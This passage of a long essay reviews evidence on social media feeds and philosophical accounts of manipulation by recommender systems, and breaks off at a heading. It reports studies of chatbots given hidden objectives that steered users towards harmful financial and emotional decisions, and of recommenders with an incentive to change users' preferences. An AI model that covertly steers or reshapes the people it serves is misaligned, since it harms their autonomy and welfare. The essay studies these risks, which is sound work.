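Applying the YouTube finding to distressing videos on TikTok would also be a mistake. People choose to subscribe to an extremist channel, whereas the late-night viewer has only lingered on a video. TikTok's algorithm predicts, among other things, how long a user will watch, according to a 2021 report that Milli and colleagues cite. Users of such a feed may make very few deliberate choices that could be separated from the algorithm's influence.

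Audits of these feeds tend to use one of two methods. Researchers can create automated accounts that linger on sad videos and record what the feed shows next. This can show how quickly a feed responds to lingering, but not how many people linger, because the researchers chose that behaviour in advance. Alternatively, researchers can collect real users' histories, which show what people saw but don't separate what the system offered from what the person picked. A convincing test would combine the two methods. It would start with real people's histories, then compare an account that keeps making their choices with one that passively accepts the system's recommendations. More extreme material in the passive account would suggest that the recommendations are responsible, while more in the other account would suggest that people's own choices are.

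Neither the viewing log nor an audit that sorts videos by topic can show whether the videos comfort or distress the person watching, so even a clear answer wouldn't settle whether people are better or worse off.

### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran the first large experiment on leaving a platform, in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time offline, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

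After four weeks off Facebook, participants continued to use it much less than they had before the experiment. They also put a lower price on it, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual estimates of Facebook's monetary value may overstate how much it benefits users. Participants may have overrated Facebook until they tried living without it. Alternatively, the time away may have changed what they wanted, in which case the earlier price accurately reflected their preferences at the time.

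*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, which took place before the 2020 presidential election. The main sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Before and after, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

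Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. These effects are small, and would move the median person to the 52.4th and 51.6th percentile respectively. In the original units, the average change was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". In a review that the paper uses for comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training improved well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. However, the control groups' mood dipped by 0.07 to 0.09 around the election, and staying off either platform made up for more than half of that.

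The Instagram result is also less certain. The researchers had registered 61 main and secondary outcomes in advance, most of them political, and after they corrected for that many tests, the Instagram effect was no longer statistically significant by their standard. The largest effect they found on Instagram, 0.111, was among women aged 18 to 24. That fits the widespread worry about young women, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs a second study. On Facebook, the gain was larger for people over 35.

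Allcott and colleagues also tracked the phones of some participants. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and had no measurable drop in total app time. Their time went to TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, web browsers and other apps. So the Instagram experiment compared Instagram with a mixture of other apps, several of which also have feeds. An experiment like this can't detect a harm that all of these feeds do equally.

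The study by Allcott and colleagues also cannot show that ranking caused the effect. They compare their results with those of Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 and estimated that access to the site worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, so if the estimate is right, a social network can worsen its users' mental health without ranking posts.

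People who join these experiments are also unusual. Meta showed the invitation to 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% completed the study. Participants had to be willing to give up the platform for $25 a week, which rules out those who value it most and perhaps those who find it hardest to stop. Seven earlier experiments of at least a week estimated the gain from leaving at between 0.02 and 0.47. The lowest and highest estimates both come from studies of about 150 people or fewer, and the weighted average is 0.11. All the estimates are positive, and the one from the largest experiment is below that average.

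The average effect can be small even if a few people are seriously harmed. The 2020 study found that leaving Facebook helped people more if they had felt worse to begin with. The 2025 study, which had a far larger sample, found no significant difference of that kind.

### Habit and self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tried to measure how much of people's everyday use they would rather avoid, which experiments on leaving don't reveal. They define addiction as a combination of habit, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a failure of self-control, where a person uses it more today than she would have chosen in advance. A habit needn't harm anybody, as when someone practises the piano every day and comes to enjoy it more.

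The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and installed software on their Android phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They used two treatments to distinguish the two forces.

To measure habit, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, which shows only that people respond to money. But using the apps less also made people want them less. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

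To measure self-control, the researchers let other participants set their own daily limits on each app, starting the next day, without paying them to do so. Someone who uses an app exactly as much as she planned has no reason to want such a limit, but 78% of those offered the tool set limits that restricted them and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

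They estimate that weak self-control adds more than 22 minutes of use a day in total, because each lapse also strengthens the habit. The bonus experiment gives a rough idea of how much more. Each cut of 56 minutes led to further cuts of 19 and 12 minutes in the following periods. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, the further cuts would total about 52 minutes, nearly as much as the original cut. Lapses of self-control happen in every period, so their after-effects accumulate in the same way, raising the 22 minutes to about 42. The researchers' full model, fitted to all the data, gives 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

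The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as how fast a habit fades. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram when the pandemic had just begun. They also used the surveys to guide people through setting their limits, which probably led more people to set them. The share rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble American adults. It also includes the use of web browsers, so it doesn't measure the effect of feeds or, more specifically, of ranking.

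Still, it bears on whether the model of Kleinberg and colleagues is right to assume that users know roughly what will happen when they open an app. People in the control group underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. They had just seen how much they had used the apps recently, which must have helped. But most of them seem to have known beforehand that they would use the apps more than they wanted to.

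People also varied widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the same experiment, report that weak self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. Most thought their phones made their lives better, while 19% thought they made them worse. A rule that capped everyone's time would help some people and annoy many others.

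The brief also estimates that overuse costs each person about $4.62 every three weeks, or some $20 billion a year for the United States. But it also cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay. People can use something too much and still be much better off for having it, as many are with food.

Features such as autoplay and endless scrolling remain hard to judge on this evidence, because the limits in the experiment blocked whole apps. Allcott and colleagues suggest distinguishing an addictive feature from one that is just enjoyable by asking whether people would choose to have it if they decided in advance. A better search tool and autoplay might both lengthen the late-night viewer's sessions, but on a Sunday afternoon she might ask to keep the search tool and have autoplay switched off for the week.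 A platform could easily run this test by recording such choices and then switching autoplay off for a random half of its users. Allcott and colleagues say more research on the distinction would help policy and litigation. The need is pressing, since a Los Angeles jury and the European Commission have already had to assess design features of this kind.

### Wishing the app did not exist

Estimates that put the benefit of platforms in the billions are usually based on how much a person would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that this is the wrong comparison if a popular app makes life worse for people who don't use it. Someone may use Instagram only because all her friends do, though she would be happiest if none of them did.

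The researchers tested this in 2023 by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on three arrangements, each lasting four weeks. The students had reason to answer honestly because they could later receive a real offer based on their answers. Among students who used the apps, the average answers were as follows.

| Arrangement | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| I leave, everyone else stays | Pay me $55 | Pay me $47 |
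| I leave, and the other participants at my university have been asked to leave too | Pay me $39 | Pay me $37 |
| All participants at my university leave, including me | I would pay $24 | I would pay $6 |

The first row shows the usual result, that people value these apps. The second is lower because an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it. The third is negative, meaning that the average user would pay to have the app gone from campus for a month.

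The first and third rows fit together once staying off has a cost of its own. Let u(1, X) be how well off a student is if she uses the app while a share X of other people do, and let u(0, X) be how well off she is if she stays off. Set her position in a world where nobody uses it, u(0, 0), at zero. Then

value of access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the app's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

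TikTok's existence is worth −$24 to the average user, and access to it is worth $55. Her utility from being the only person not on it, u(0, X), is therefore −24 − 55 = −$79. It makes sense for her to use TikTok, because losing $24 is better than losing $79, but she would be better off if it had never come to campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

When the researchers asked users why they stayed, users of both apps most often cited a fear of missing out. To check that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies, the researchers repeated the exercise with map apps. Students still put a clearly positive value on map apps when told that everyone would lose them.

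The averages hide disagreement here too. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay something for the shared month's break, but only 46% of Instagram users would. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports survey answers that differ from these shares in opposite directions. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Some students may want a month's break from TikTok together with their friends without wanting it gone for good. If so, the experiment overstates how many are trapped in the full sense of using a platform they would rather did not exist.

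There are other reasons to be cautious. The students were more likely to be women than the apps' users in general, and about half of those who began the survey didn't take part in the deactivation study. The shared break would happen only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and on average Instagram participants put the chance of that at about 45%. However, those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the app's existence, which suggests that disbelief weakened the result. The students' fear of missing out could also be exaggerated, since someone who expects to be left out may find that her friends text her instead.

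Even so, the result weakens the inference from use to benefit in a way that the other evidence doesn't. A defender of engagement can attribute the late-night viewer's fortieth video to poor self-control and reply that most people manage better. But students can be caught in the trap without making any mistake. Their choice shows that they prefer using the app to being alone in not using it, but the company's records don't show whether they would rather the app didn't exist. If the app's popularity has made a user's alternatives less enjoyable, a visit can be better than any of them, as the model of Kleinberg and colleagues requires, and still leave her worse off than before the app existed.

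This argument doesn't depend on ranking. Instagram could trap people just as well if it showed posts in date order, as long as everyone they knew was on it. Optimising for satisfaction instead of engagement wouldn't necessarily release them either, because a better app attracts more users and may make staying off lonelier. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the features that make people afraid of being left out, which differ from the features that keep them scrolling.

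The trap also makes it harder to interpret experiments that pay people to leave. Someone who deactivates Instagram alone still has friends who talk about what happened on it. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people would value other social apps much more if an American ban removed everyone from TikTok at once than if they left by themselves, presumably because their friends would be moving to those apps too. So a gain of 0.04 or 0.06 standard deviations from leaving alone is a poor guide to what would happen if a platform closed. The gain should be larger because people would no longer be missing out, but they might all move to another feed ranked for engagement.

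## When is a recommendation manipulation?

Someone tricked into going to a party has still been tricked, even if she enjoys it. Similarly, a feed could leave its users no worse off and still influence them in ways they have reason to resent. Experiments on mood and screen time therefore can't settle whether feeds manipulate people. That depends on how a feed gets people to watch, and philosophers disagree about which methods count as manipulation. They mostly place it somewhere between forcing people to do things and openly giving them reasons.

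### Acting on different parts of a decision

Burr and colleagues model the user as following the same decision rule as the recommender, but with her own options, beliefs and values. They classify influences by which part of her decision the system acts on.

- Coercion restricts her actions, by blocking some or attaching conditions to them. Their example is a user who needs information and has to sit through a promotional video that she can't skip.
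- Deception leaves her options alone but gives her a false idea of what they are worth, as clickbait does.
- Trading offers her something that should benefit both sides. A news site recommends the articles she will value most, and gets her visit in return.
- Nudging works through her mental shortcuts. A system might use an emotional association or social pressure to get her to click on something that suits the operator better than it suits her, without misrepresenting it.

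Suppose the late-night viewer could watch a cookery video worth 3 to her. Another video's thumbnail leads her to believe there is a 70% chance that the video contains an interview she would love. The video would be worth 6 with the interview and 1 without it, so she expects 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5 and clicks. There is no interview, so she gets a video worth only 1. Her reasoning was sound, but the thumbnail had misled her about the probability. A coercive system would instead have removed the cookery video, while a nudge might have started the other video automatically so that she never compared the two.

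Burr and colleagues count both trading and nudging as persuasion, which they define as any influence without coercion or deception. The two can overlap, because trading depends on who gains and nudging on how the influence works. A shop that puts its best offer at the top of the screen may be doing both. Burr and colleagues accept that nudges can help users and that some nudging is unavoidable, since every list has to start with something. Showing that a particular nudge is wrong therefore takes a further argument.

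### Is an unskippable advertisement coercion?

Burr and colleagues call the unskippable video advertisement a "mild" form of coercion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes a stricter definition from the philosopher Allen Wood, under which coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable choice. An advertisement before a comedy clip then looks more like a trade, because the viewer can close the app instead. But someone who has opened a first-aid video because her child is choking may have no acceptable alternative to waiting, so the same fifteen-second advertisement could be coercive for her.

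The same test applies to a whole platform. Burr and colleagues mention a German antitrust case about whether Facebook had used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on data collection. Users could refuse and leave, but Bursztyn and colleagues found that people can lose out by leaving when everyone else stays. For most people, that loss hardly makes leaving unacceptable, though it might for someone whose work depends on the platform.

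Carroll and colleagues add that a search engine could exert coercive power by hiding results from people who rely on it. "Coercion" seems the wrong word, because people normally know when someone is coercing them, and a user can't tell that a result is missing.

### Nudges that adjust to one person

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of the nudge, defined it as a feature of a choice's setting that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. In one of their examples, a cafeteria gives everyone in the queue the same nudge by putting the fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

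A hypernudge is a nudge that software continually adjusts to one person (Yeung 2016, *‘Hypernudge’*). Yeung contrasts Google Maps with a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route to one driver and, if she ignores it, works out a new one from her current location. It adjusts to her behaviour, her surroundings and patterns in everyone else's data. The operator can also keep what it learns and use it for other purposes. A single hypernudge by Facebook can reach millions of people, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

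Personalised influence can be effective. Burr and colleagues cite experiments involving 3.5 million people, in which messages matched to personality produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These are the best results, and they come from persuasive messages such as advertisements, not feeds. Burr and colleagues also note that most companies at the time used cruder nudges, such as defaults.

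Yeung discusses two complaints that nudges are manipulative. The first is that people may use them for bad ends. Yeung's example is an experiment in which Facebook altered nearly 700,000 news feeds to test whether other people's emotions affected what users posted. Facebook defended the experiment as an attempt to improve its service. The second is that a nudge which exploits people's irrationality bypasses their reasoning and treats them with contempt, even when the end is good.

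Few drivers feel manipulated when Google Maps changes their route, because they chose the destination. This suggests that continual adjustment isn't wrong in itself. The recommender also adjusts its suggestions whenever the late-night viewer scrolls past something, but it does so to serve a goal the operator chose.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly influences another person's decision by exploiting her vulnerabilities. The influence is hidden in that she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it. The vulnerability can be a bias that nearly everyone has, or something specific to her, such as loneliness late at night.

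Hiddenness matters because people can respond to an influence they know about. Someone who knows that a salesman earns a commission, for example, can discount his advice. Hiddenness also separates manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, because threats and arguments are made openly. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation can damage a person's economic interests, but that its deeper harm is to her autonomy.

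Researchers still use definitions like this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on language models, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. The small change in wording, that the objective must be hidden, matters for feeds because most people know that platforms want their attention. A feed can therefore hide its method while its objective is hardly hidden.

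Klenk (2022) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. She can see what he is doing. In another of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert who hadn't planned to have children starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how such targeting works, but the advertisements still make her doubt her decision.

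Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that these cases belong in other categories. Carroll and colleagues, who think covertness is probably necessary, say that someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. The marketing expert doesn't fit either category, because she never agreed to the influence, but nobody left her with only one acceptable choice. The advertisements seem closer to manipulation than to coercion.

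Klenk has another objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about examples. If manipulation has to stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether somebody manipulated her then depends partly on how alert she was, and a victim who could have noticed may seem partly at fault. The view also makes it tempting to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. A defender could reply that trying to hide the influence is enough, but Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues reject this.

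### Manipulation as indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows them reasons to do so. The father is therefore manipulating his daughter if he uses guilt simply because it works, even if he has a good reason he could offer, such as a recent crime near her hotel.

Klenk first called this "carelessness" but later changed the term to "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made manipulators sound lazy, when many of them plan with great care. "Indifference" fits engagement ranking well, because a system that ranks a video by predicted viewing time alone would rank it just as highly even if it gave the user no reason to watch.

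The main difficulty with Klenk's account is its breadth. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children, and that this is often permissible. Someone who arranges a shop's shelves purely by what sells would also count as a manipulator. Klenk doesn't see this as a problem, because the account treats "manipulation" as a neutral term and leaves the question of when it is wrong to a separate theory. But people who call a feed manipulative usually mean it as an accusation, and on Klenk's account they would still have to show what was wrong with the feed.

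### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They describe four things on which a definition could depend, and the difficulty with each.

| Test | What it asks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would influencing the user in this way raise the system's reward in training? | A system may never act on an incentive |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it were planning for the effect? | Researchers disagree about how to measure this |
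| Covertness | How far is the user unaware of the influence? | It is unclear what she would need to know |
| Harm | Would she have been better off without it? | The answer depends on values and on the comparison |

Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If an arrow runs from a recommendation to the user's habits, and another from her habits to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to change her habits. The incentive also depends on how far ahead the system optimises. A recommender can't get someone addicted with a single video, but one that planned over months might gain by trying. Carroll and colleagues note the irony that some platforms have considered longer-term objectives partly to reduce clickbait.

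Harm is hard to assess. Making consent the default on organ donation forms greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to change it. Many would call that a good result, while others would say that it bypassed people's judgement. Classifying every intentional influence as manipulation would avoid the need to assess harm, but it would also include a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster, even if the pupils had asked for it.

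A video might pass two of these tests and fail two, and Carroll and colleagues don't say which combination amounts to manipulation. The tests still make it easier to see what people disagree about.

### What if nobody intended it?

Susser and colleagues require the hidden influence to be intentional, and Klenk's manipulator has an aim and picks a method. The late-night viewer's case doesn't seem to involve anyone like that, so on a strict reading nobody manipulated her. The engineers who set the weight on dwell time had never heard of her. The ranking model predicted that videos about loneliness would hold her attention at one in the morning, but it had no intentions towards her.

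It would be odd if a company could escape the charge of manipulation just by automating what a human manipulator would do. A barman who noticed that a customer was loneliest just before closing time, and always offered her another drink then, couldn't defend himself by saying that he was only thinking about sales. Still, the requirement of intention is useful because it excludes influences like rain, which may also keep the viewer indoors with her phone but doesn't manipulate her.

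One proposal is to look for intention in the people behind the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intention could come from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the aims of whoever uses it, or the effects that someone could have foreseen. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, thinks that human manipulators needn't be aware of an intention to manipulate. It is enough that they pursue an aim and are reckless about the means. A company that wants more viewing time and doesn't care how its system gets it fits that description.

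People can set a system's objective without choosing the methods it uses to influence users. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that Sabour and colleagues gave chatbots hidden objectives without telling them which tactics to use, and the chatbots steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. A feed also finds its own methods, although "get users to watch more" is a less sinister objective than those in the experiment.

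This proposal works best when the company could have known what would happen. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to push angry content and clickbait down their rankings, and a company that has done this can hardly claim not to know that engagement ranking favours such material. The proposal works less well for a weakness that a model found on its own and nobody has looked for. *Manipulation and the AI Act* acknowledges that deep learning complicates matters, and that foreseeable harm is closer to negligence than to intention. Negligence may be serious, but accusing a company of it is different from accusing it of intentional manipulation.

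Another proposal is to judge intent by what the system does and what training rewards. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Franklin, Tomei and Gorman say that an AI system can have intent without reasoning or planning as humans do, if its behaviour shows a systematic pattern aimed at an outcome rather than happening by chance. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

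The late-night viewer's feed roughly meets these conditions for keeping her watching. The system had other videos to show, it records how long she stays, it predicts that this video will hold her, and a longer stay raises its score. One might object that it has learned a correlation and doesn't foresee a cause. But the conditions are much harder to meet for exploiting her loneliness, because the system doesn't observe loneliness and no part of its score depends on it. So the feed may intend to keep her watching without intending to exploit her weakness, whereas the barman intends both. Intending to keep her watching may be enough for manipulation by Baron's standard, given enough recklessness, but the definition from Susser and colleagues seems to require more.

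Carroll and colleagues draw on the idea that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. This idea also distinguishes the feed from the weather. If the viewer started going to bed at ten, a feed that learns from her behaviour might soon show her the same videos at nine, but the rain wouldn't come any earlier.

Testing one model in this way could still miss a strategy that develops over many versions. Engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems, and they tend to keep the versions that do best. Carroll and colleagues warn that this process might favour strategies that change users over a long period, even if each model predicts only the next reaction. Such a strategy would result from many small selections, without any model or engineer having planned it.

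The remaining proposal is to drop the requirement of intent. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on influence that isn't accidental, whether or not anyone intended it, partly so that recommender systems can count as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent would cover too much. Suppose a system shows some videos at random to learn how people react, and one of them upsets a grieving user and keeps her watching. The influence is covert and harmful, and the system's objective rewards it, but it seems accidental. Klenk's requirement handles this case, because the influence stops being accidental only when the system chooses such videos again because they kept her watching. According to Carroll and colleagues, financial regulators have taken both approaches, requiring intent for market manipulation in the United States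 but not in the United Kingdom.

Klenk's test seems the most useful of these for judging a recommendation, because it doesn't require deciding whether software has intentions. What the company knew matters more for the separate question of whom to blame.

### Are most recommendations innocent?

In *Recommender Systems, Manipulation and Private Autonomy*, Grisse (2023) concludes that recommender systems influence people but aren't generally manipulative. Someone has to decide what goes at the top of a page, just as a shopkeeper has to decide what goes in the window. Users know that commercial platforms have commercial interests, and they can easily ignore most offers. Even a "bestseller" label, which may play on people's tendency to follow the crowd, gives them true and relevant information.

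Grisse makes exceptions. A ranking can be manipulative if it secretly depends on something users wouldn't expect, such as a payment from the seller. A system can also be manipulative if it detects users' emotions and offers them products at a vulnerable moment, or if it plays on their fears about health or money while they are busy with something else.

Disclosure wouldn't always help. In one of Grisse's examples, a platform advertises mascara to a woman because it has detected that she feels insecure. Telling her this wouldn't be enough, because she would also need to know that the platform expects insecure people to buy on impulse and accept its price. This suggests that an influence stays hidden until users know how it is supposed to work on them, which companies are unlikely to tell them.

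Grisse's conclusion concerns only private autonomy, the freedom to shape one's own legal relationships. Choosing a song on Spotify or a film on Netflix creates no new obligation, so Grisse sees no problem for private autonomy even if the service bases its suggestions on the user's mood. The late-night viewer doesn't sign or buy anything, so her case falls outside Grisse's legal concern, but the feed may still treat her badly.

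Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, give a different reason to doubt that manipulation of individuals is the main problem. They discuss the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with interventions that shape their behaviour, which includes recommenders, search and online advertising. They distinguish interactional criticisms, about what one party does to another, from structural ones, about the social arrangements that result. They argue that objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation each have more force in their structural form, and that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy.

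The late-night viewer's complaint that a company took advantage of her is interactional. A structural complaint would be that a few companies decide what billions of people see, although nobody gave them the authority. This complaint could be justified even if no single recommendation wronged anyone. Benn and Lazar point out that effects too small to matter to each person can add up to a significant effect on society. They also think the two kinds of complaint call for different remedies. An individual's claim doesn't need other people's agreement to be valid, but a society has to decide together how to distribute power and knowledge.

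This is a good reason not to let the whole debate depend on the definition of manipulation. But legitimate authority wouldn't make every recommendation acceptable, because a platform with a full democratic mandate could still trick someone with a misleading thumbnail.

### One video, recommended in four ways

Suppose the late-night viewer's app has a twelve-minute video with sensible advice on making friends in a new city. She might come across it in any of these ways:

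- Search: on a Sunday afternoon she searches for advice on making friends, and the video comes up first.
- Thumbnail: the picture shows a famous actor who isn't in the video.
- Autoplay: another video ends, and this one starts after a five-second countdown.
- Weak hour: the system has learned that she rarely stops watching after one in the morning, so it shows her the video then. During the day it would rank much lower.

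None of the accounts discusses this exact case, so the table applies their criteria to it.

| Account | Search | Thumbnail | Autoplay | Weak hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burr and colleagues | Trading | Deception | Nudging | Nudging that adapts to her |
| Yeung | Hypernudge, but in reply to her request | Deception, personalised or not | More like a speed hump | Hypernudge |
| Susser and colleagues | Not manipulation if nothing unexpected affects the ranking | Manipulation | Probably not, since she sees the countdown | Manipulation if someone intended it |
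| Klenk | Manipulation only if the ranking ignores whether the video helps her | Manipulation | Probably manipulation | Manipulation |
| Carroll and colleagues | Incentive, but little covertness or harm | Incentive, covertness and some harm | Incentive and designers' intent, but little covertness | Incentive and covertness; intent and harm disputed |
| Grisse | Not manipulative if she would expect the criteria | Misleading | Probably not, if she can easily stop it | Outside private autonomy unless it leads to a contract |

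The accounts come closest to agreeing about the thumbnail, but they leave open who the manipulator is. The uploader probably chose the picture, and the recommender, which did not create the deception, rewarded it by promoting the video because people clicked.

Klenk would call the recommendation manipulative if the video came first in her search results only because people watch it for a long time, even though the video was exactly what she needed. Burr and colleagues would call the same recommendation a trade that benefited both sides. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Klenk doesn't think all manipulation is wrong.

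The hidden-influence view and Klenk's view differ more seriously on autoplay. The countdown hides nothing, but it gives the viewer no reason to watch and relies on doing nothing being easier than pressing a button. Uber has used a similar method with its drivers, who can see the next trip being lined up before they have decided whether to continue. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues on phone use suggests that many people know they will use an app more than they want to and do so anyway. The hidden-influence view would be much stronger if awareness protected people, so on this point the evidence favours Klenk.

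Intention matters most in the case of the video recommended at one in the morning. If an employee had chosen that hour because the viewer is lonely then, Susser and colleagues could easily call it manipulation. If a model selected the same hour by predicting dwell time, their definition is hard to apply, although her experience is identical. The harm test could also give a different result from the other tests. If she watches the video, joins a choir the next week and makes friends, she is better off, but the system still influenced her in a way she didn't know about.

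Benn and Lazar would ask the same question about all four recommendations: who gave the company the authority to make such choices for so many people? That question is about the whole platform, so answering it can't explain why the thumbnail seems worse than the search result.

Knowing that someone is weak at a certain hour isn't objectionable in itself. Burr and colleagues describe a fitness tracker that works out the best time to remind a user of her commitment to improve her sleep. The message tells her that getting ready now will help her be in bed by 11.15. The tracker relies on much the same knowledge as a feed that keeps her up, but it states its purpose, gives her a reason and serves a goal she chose herself.

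## Is it wrong for a system to change what its user wants?

A feed can change what its user wants. A fitness tracker that reminds someone to go to bed leaves her goals as they were, and so does a feed that only keeps her up. But after a year of videos about loneliness, she might believe that most people her age have no friends, or she might stop wanting company. It is then hard to say whether the feed serves her, because the answer depends on whether we judge by what she wanted before or by what she wants now.

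### New beliefs and new values

Burr and colleagues call lasting changes of this kind second-order effects. A second-order effect changes either the user's beliefs (her P in the decision rule) or her values (her U), and so influences her later choices, whereas a misleading thumbnail affects only one choice. People learn from experience, as the software does, so a system rewarded only for the next click can cause both kinds of change without anyone intending it.

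A feed can change a user's beliefs because it is an unrepresentative sample of the world. It contains what the system expects her to click on, but according to Burr and colleagues, people treat it as representative. Someone who sees forty videos a night about friendless thirty-year-olds may conclude that such people are very common. This change is at least easy to criticise, because the belief is true or false and she would presumably rather not be wrong. A change in her tastes is harder to criticise because tastes can't be checked in this way. If she used to prefer dinner with friends and now prefers an evening alone with her phone, no survey can show that she has made a mistake.

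Feedback determines whether a small change stays small. In negative feedback, a change sets off a response that reduces it. For example, a traveller books a holiday, no longer needs one and leaves the site. In positive feedback, the response makes the change bigger. Burr and colleagues describe a reader whose politics lead him to certain articles. The system recommends more of them, his views shift to fit what he reads, and he starts to click on even more extreme articles. They also describe a user who finds something rewarding on a site and comes back for more, and the system learns from this how to reward her.

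They present both loops as possibilities, and say that the research on addiction was insufficient. On politics, they cite a study by researchers working with Facebook, who found that Facebook's ranking only slightly reduced how much users saw from the other political side, and that users' choice of friends mattered more. Loops also weaken because people get bored.

### Why it can pay to change the user

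Suppose a system chooses to show a user either topic A or topic B in each of ten rounds. At first, she clicks on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.4. Once she has seen B twice, she acquires a taste for it, and from then on she clicks on B with probability 0.9 and on A with probability 0.3. Seeing A doesn't affect these probabilities.

| Rounds the system counts | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always B |
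|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A system that plans one round at a time always shows A and gets 6 clicks. A system that plans over all ten rounds gets few clicks in the first two, but changes her tastes so that she likes B, and ends with 8. Nobody asked it to change her tastes, and it can do so without representing them, as long as it learns that showing B early tends to be followed by more clicks later.

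The change loses 0.4 clicks once and gains 0.3 in every later round, so over enough rounds it increases the total. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. The proof concerns a user with two possible sets of preferences, where one action moves her irreversibly from the first to the second. The system maximises total reward, with each reward judged by the user's preferences at the time. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the move, the system will make the move, provided it plans far enough ahead.

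Neither a short planning horizon nor a long one is safe in general. The obvious remedy, stopping systems from planning, works in this example and would rule out any influence that takes several steps or is rewarded late. But Carroll and colleagues point out that short-sightedness has hidden drawbacks too. Clickbait gets a click now and makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while a more patient one may not. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, go further and argue that short-sighted recommendation deprives users of a good deal of long-term benefit.

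### Do learning systems find this out for themselves?

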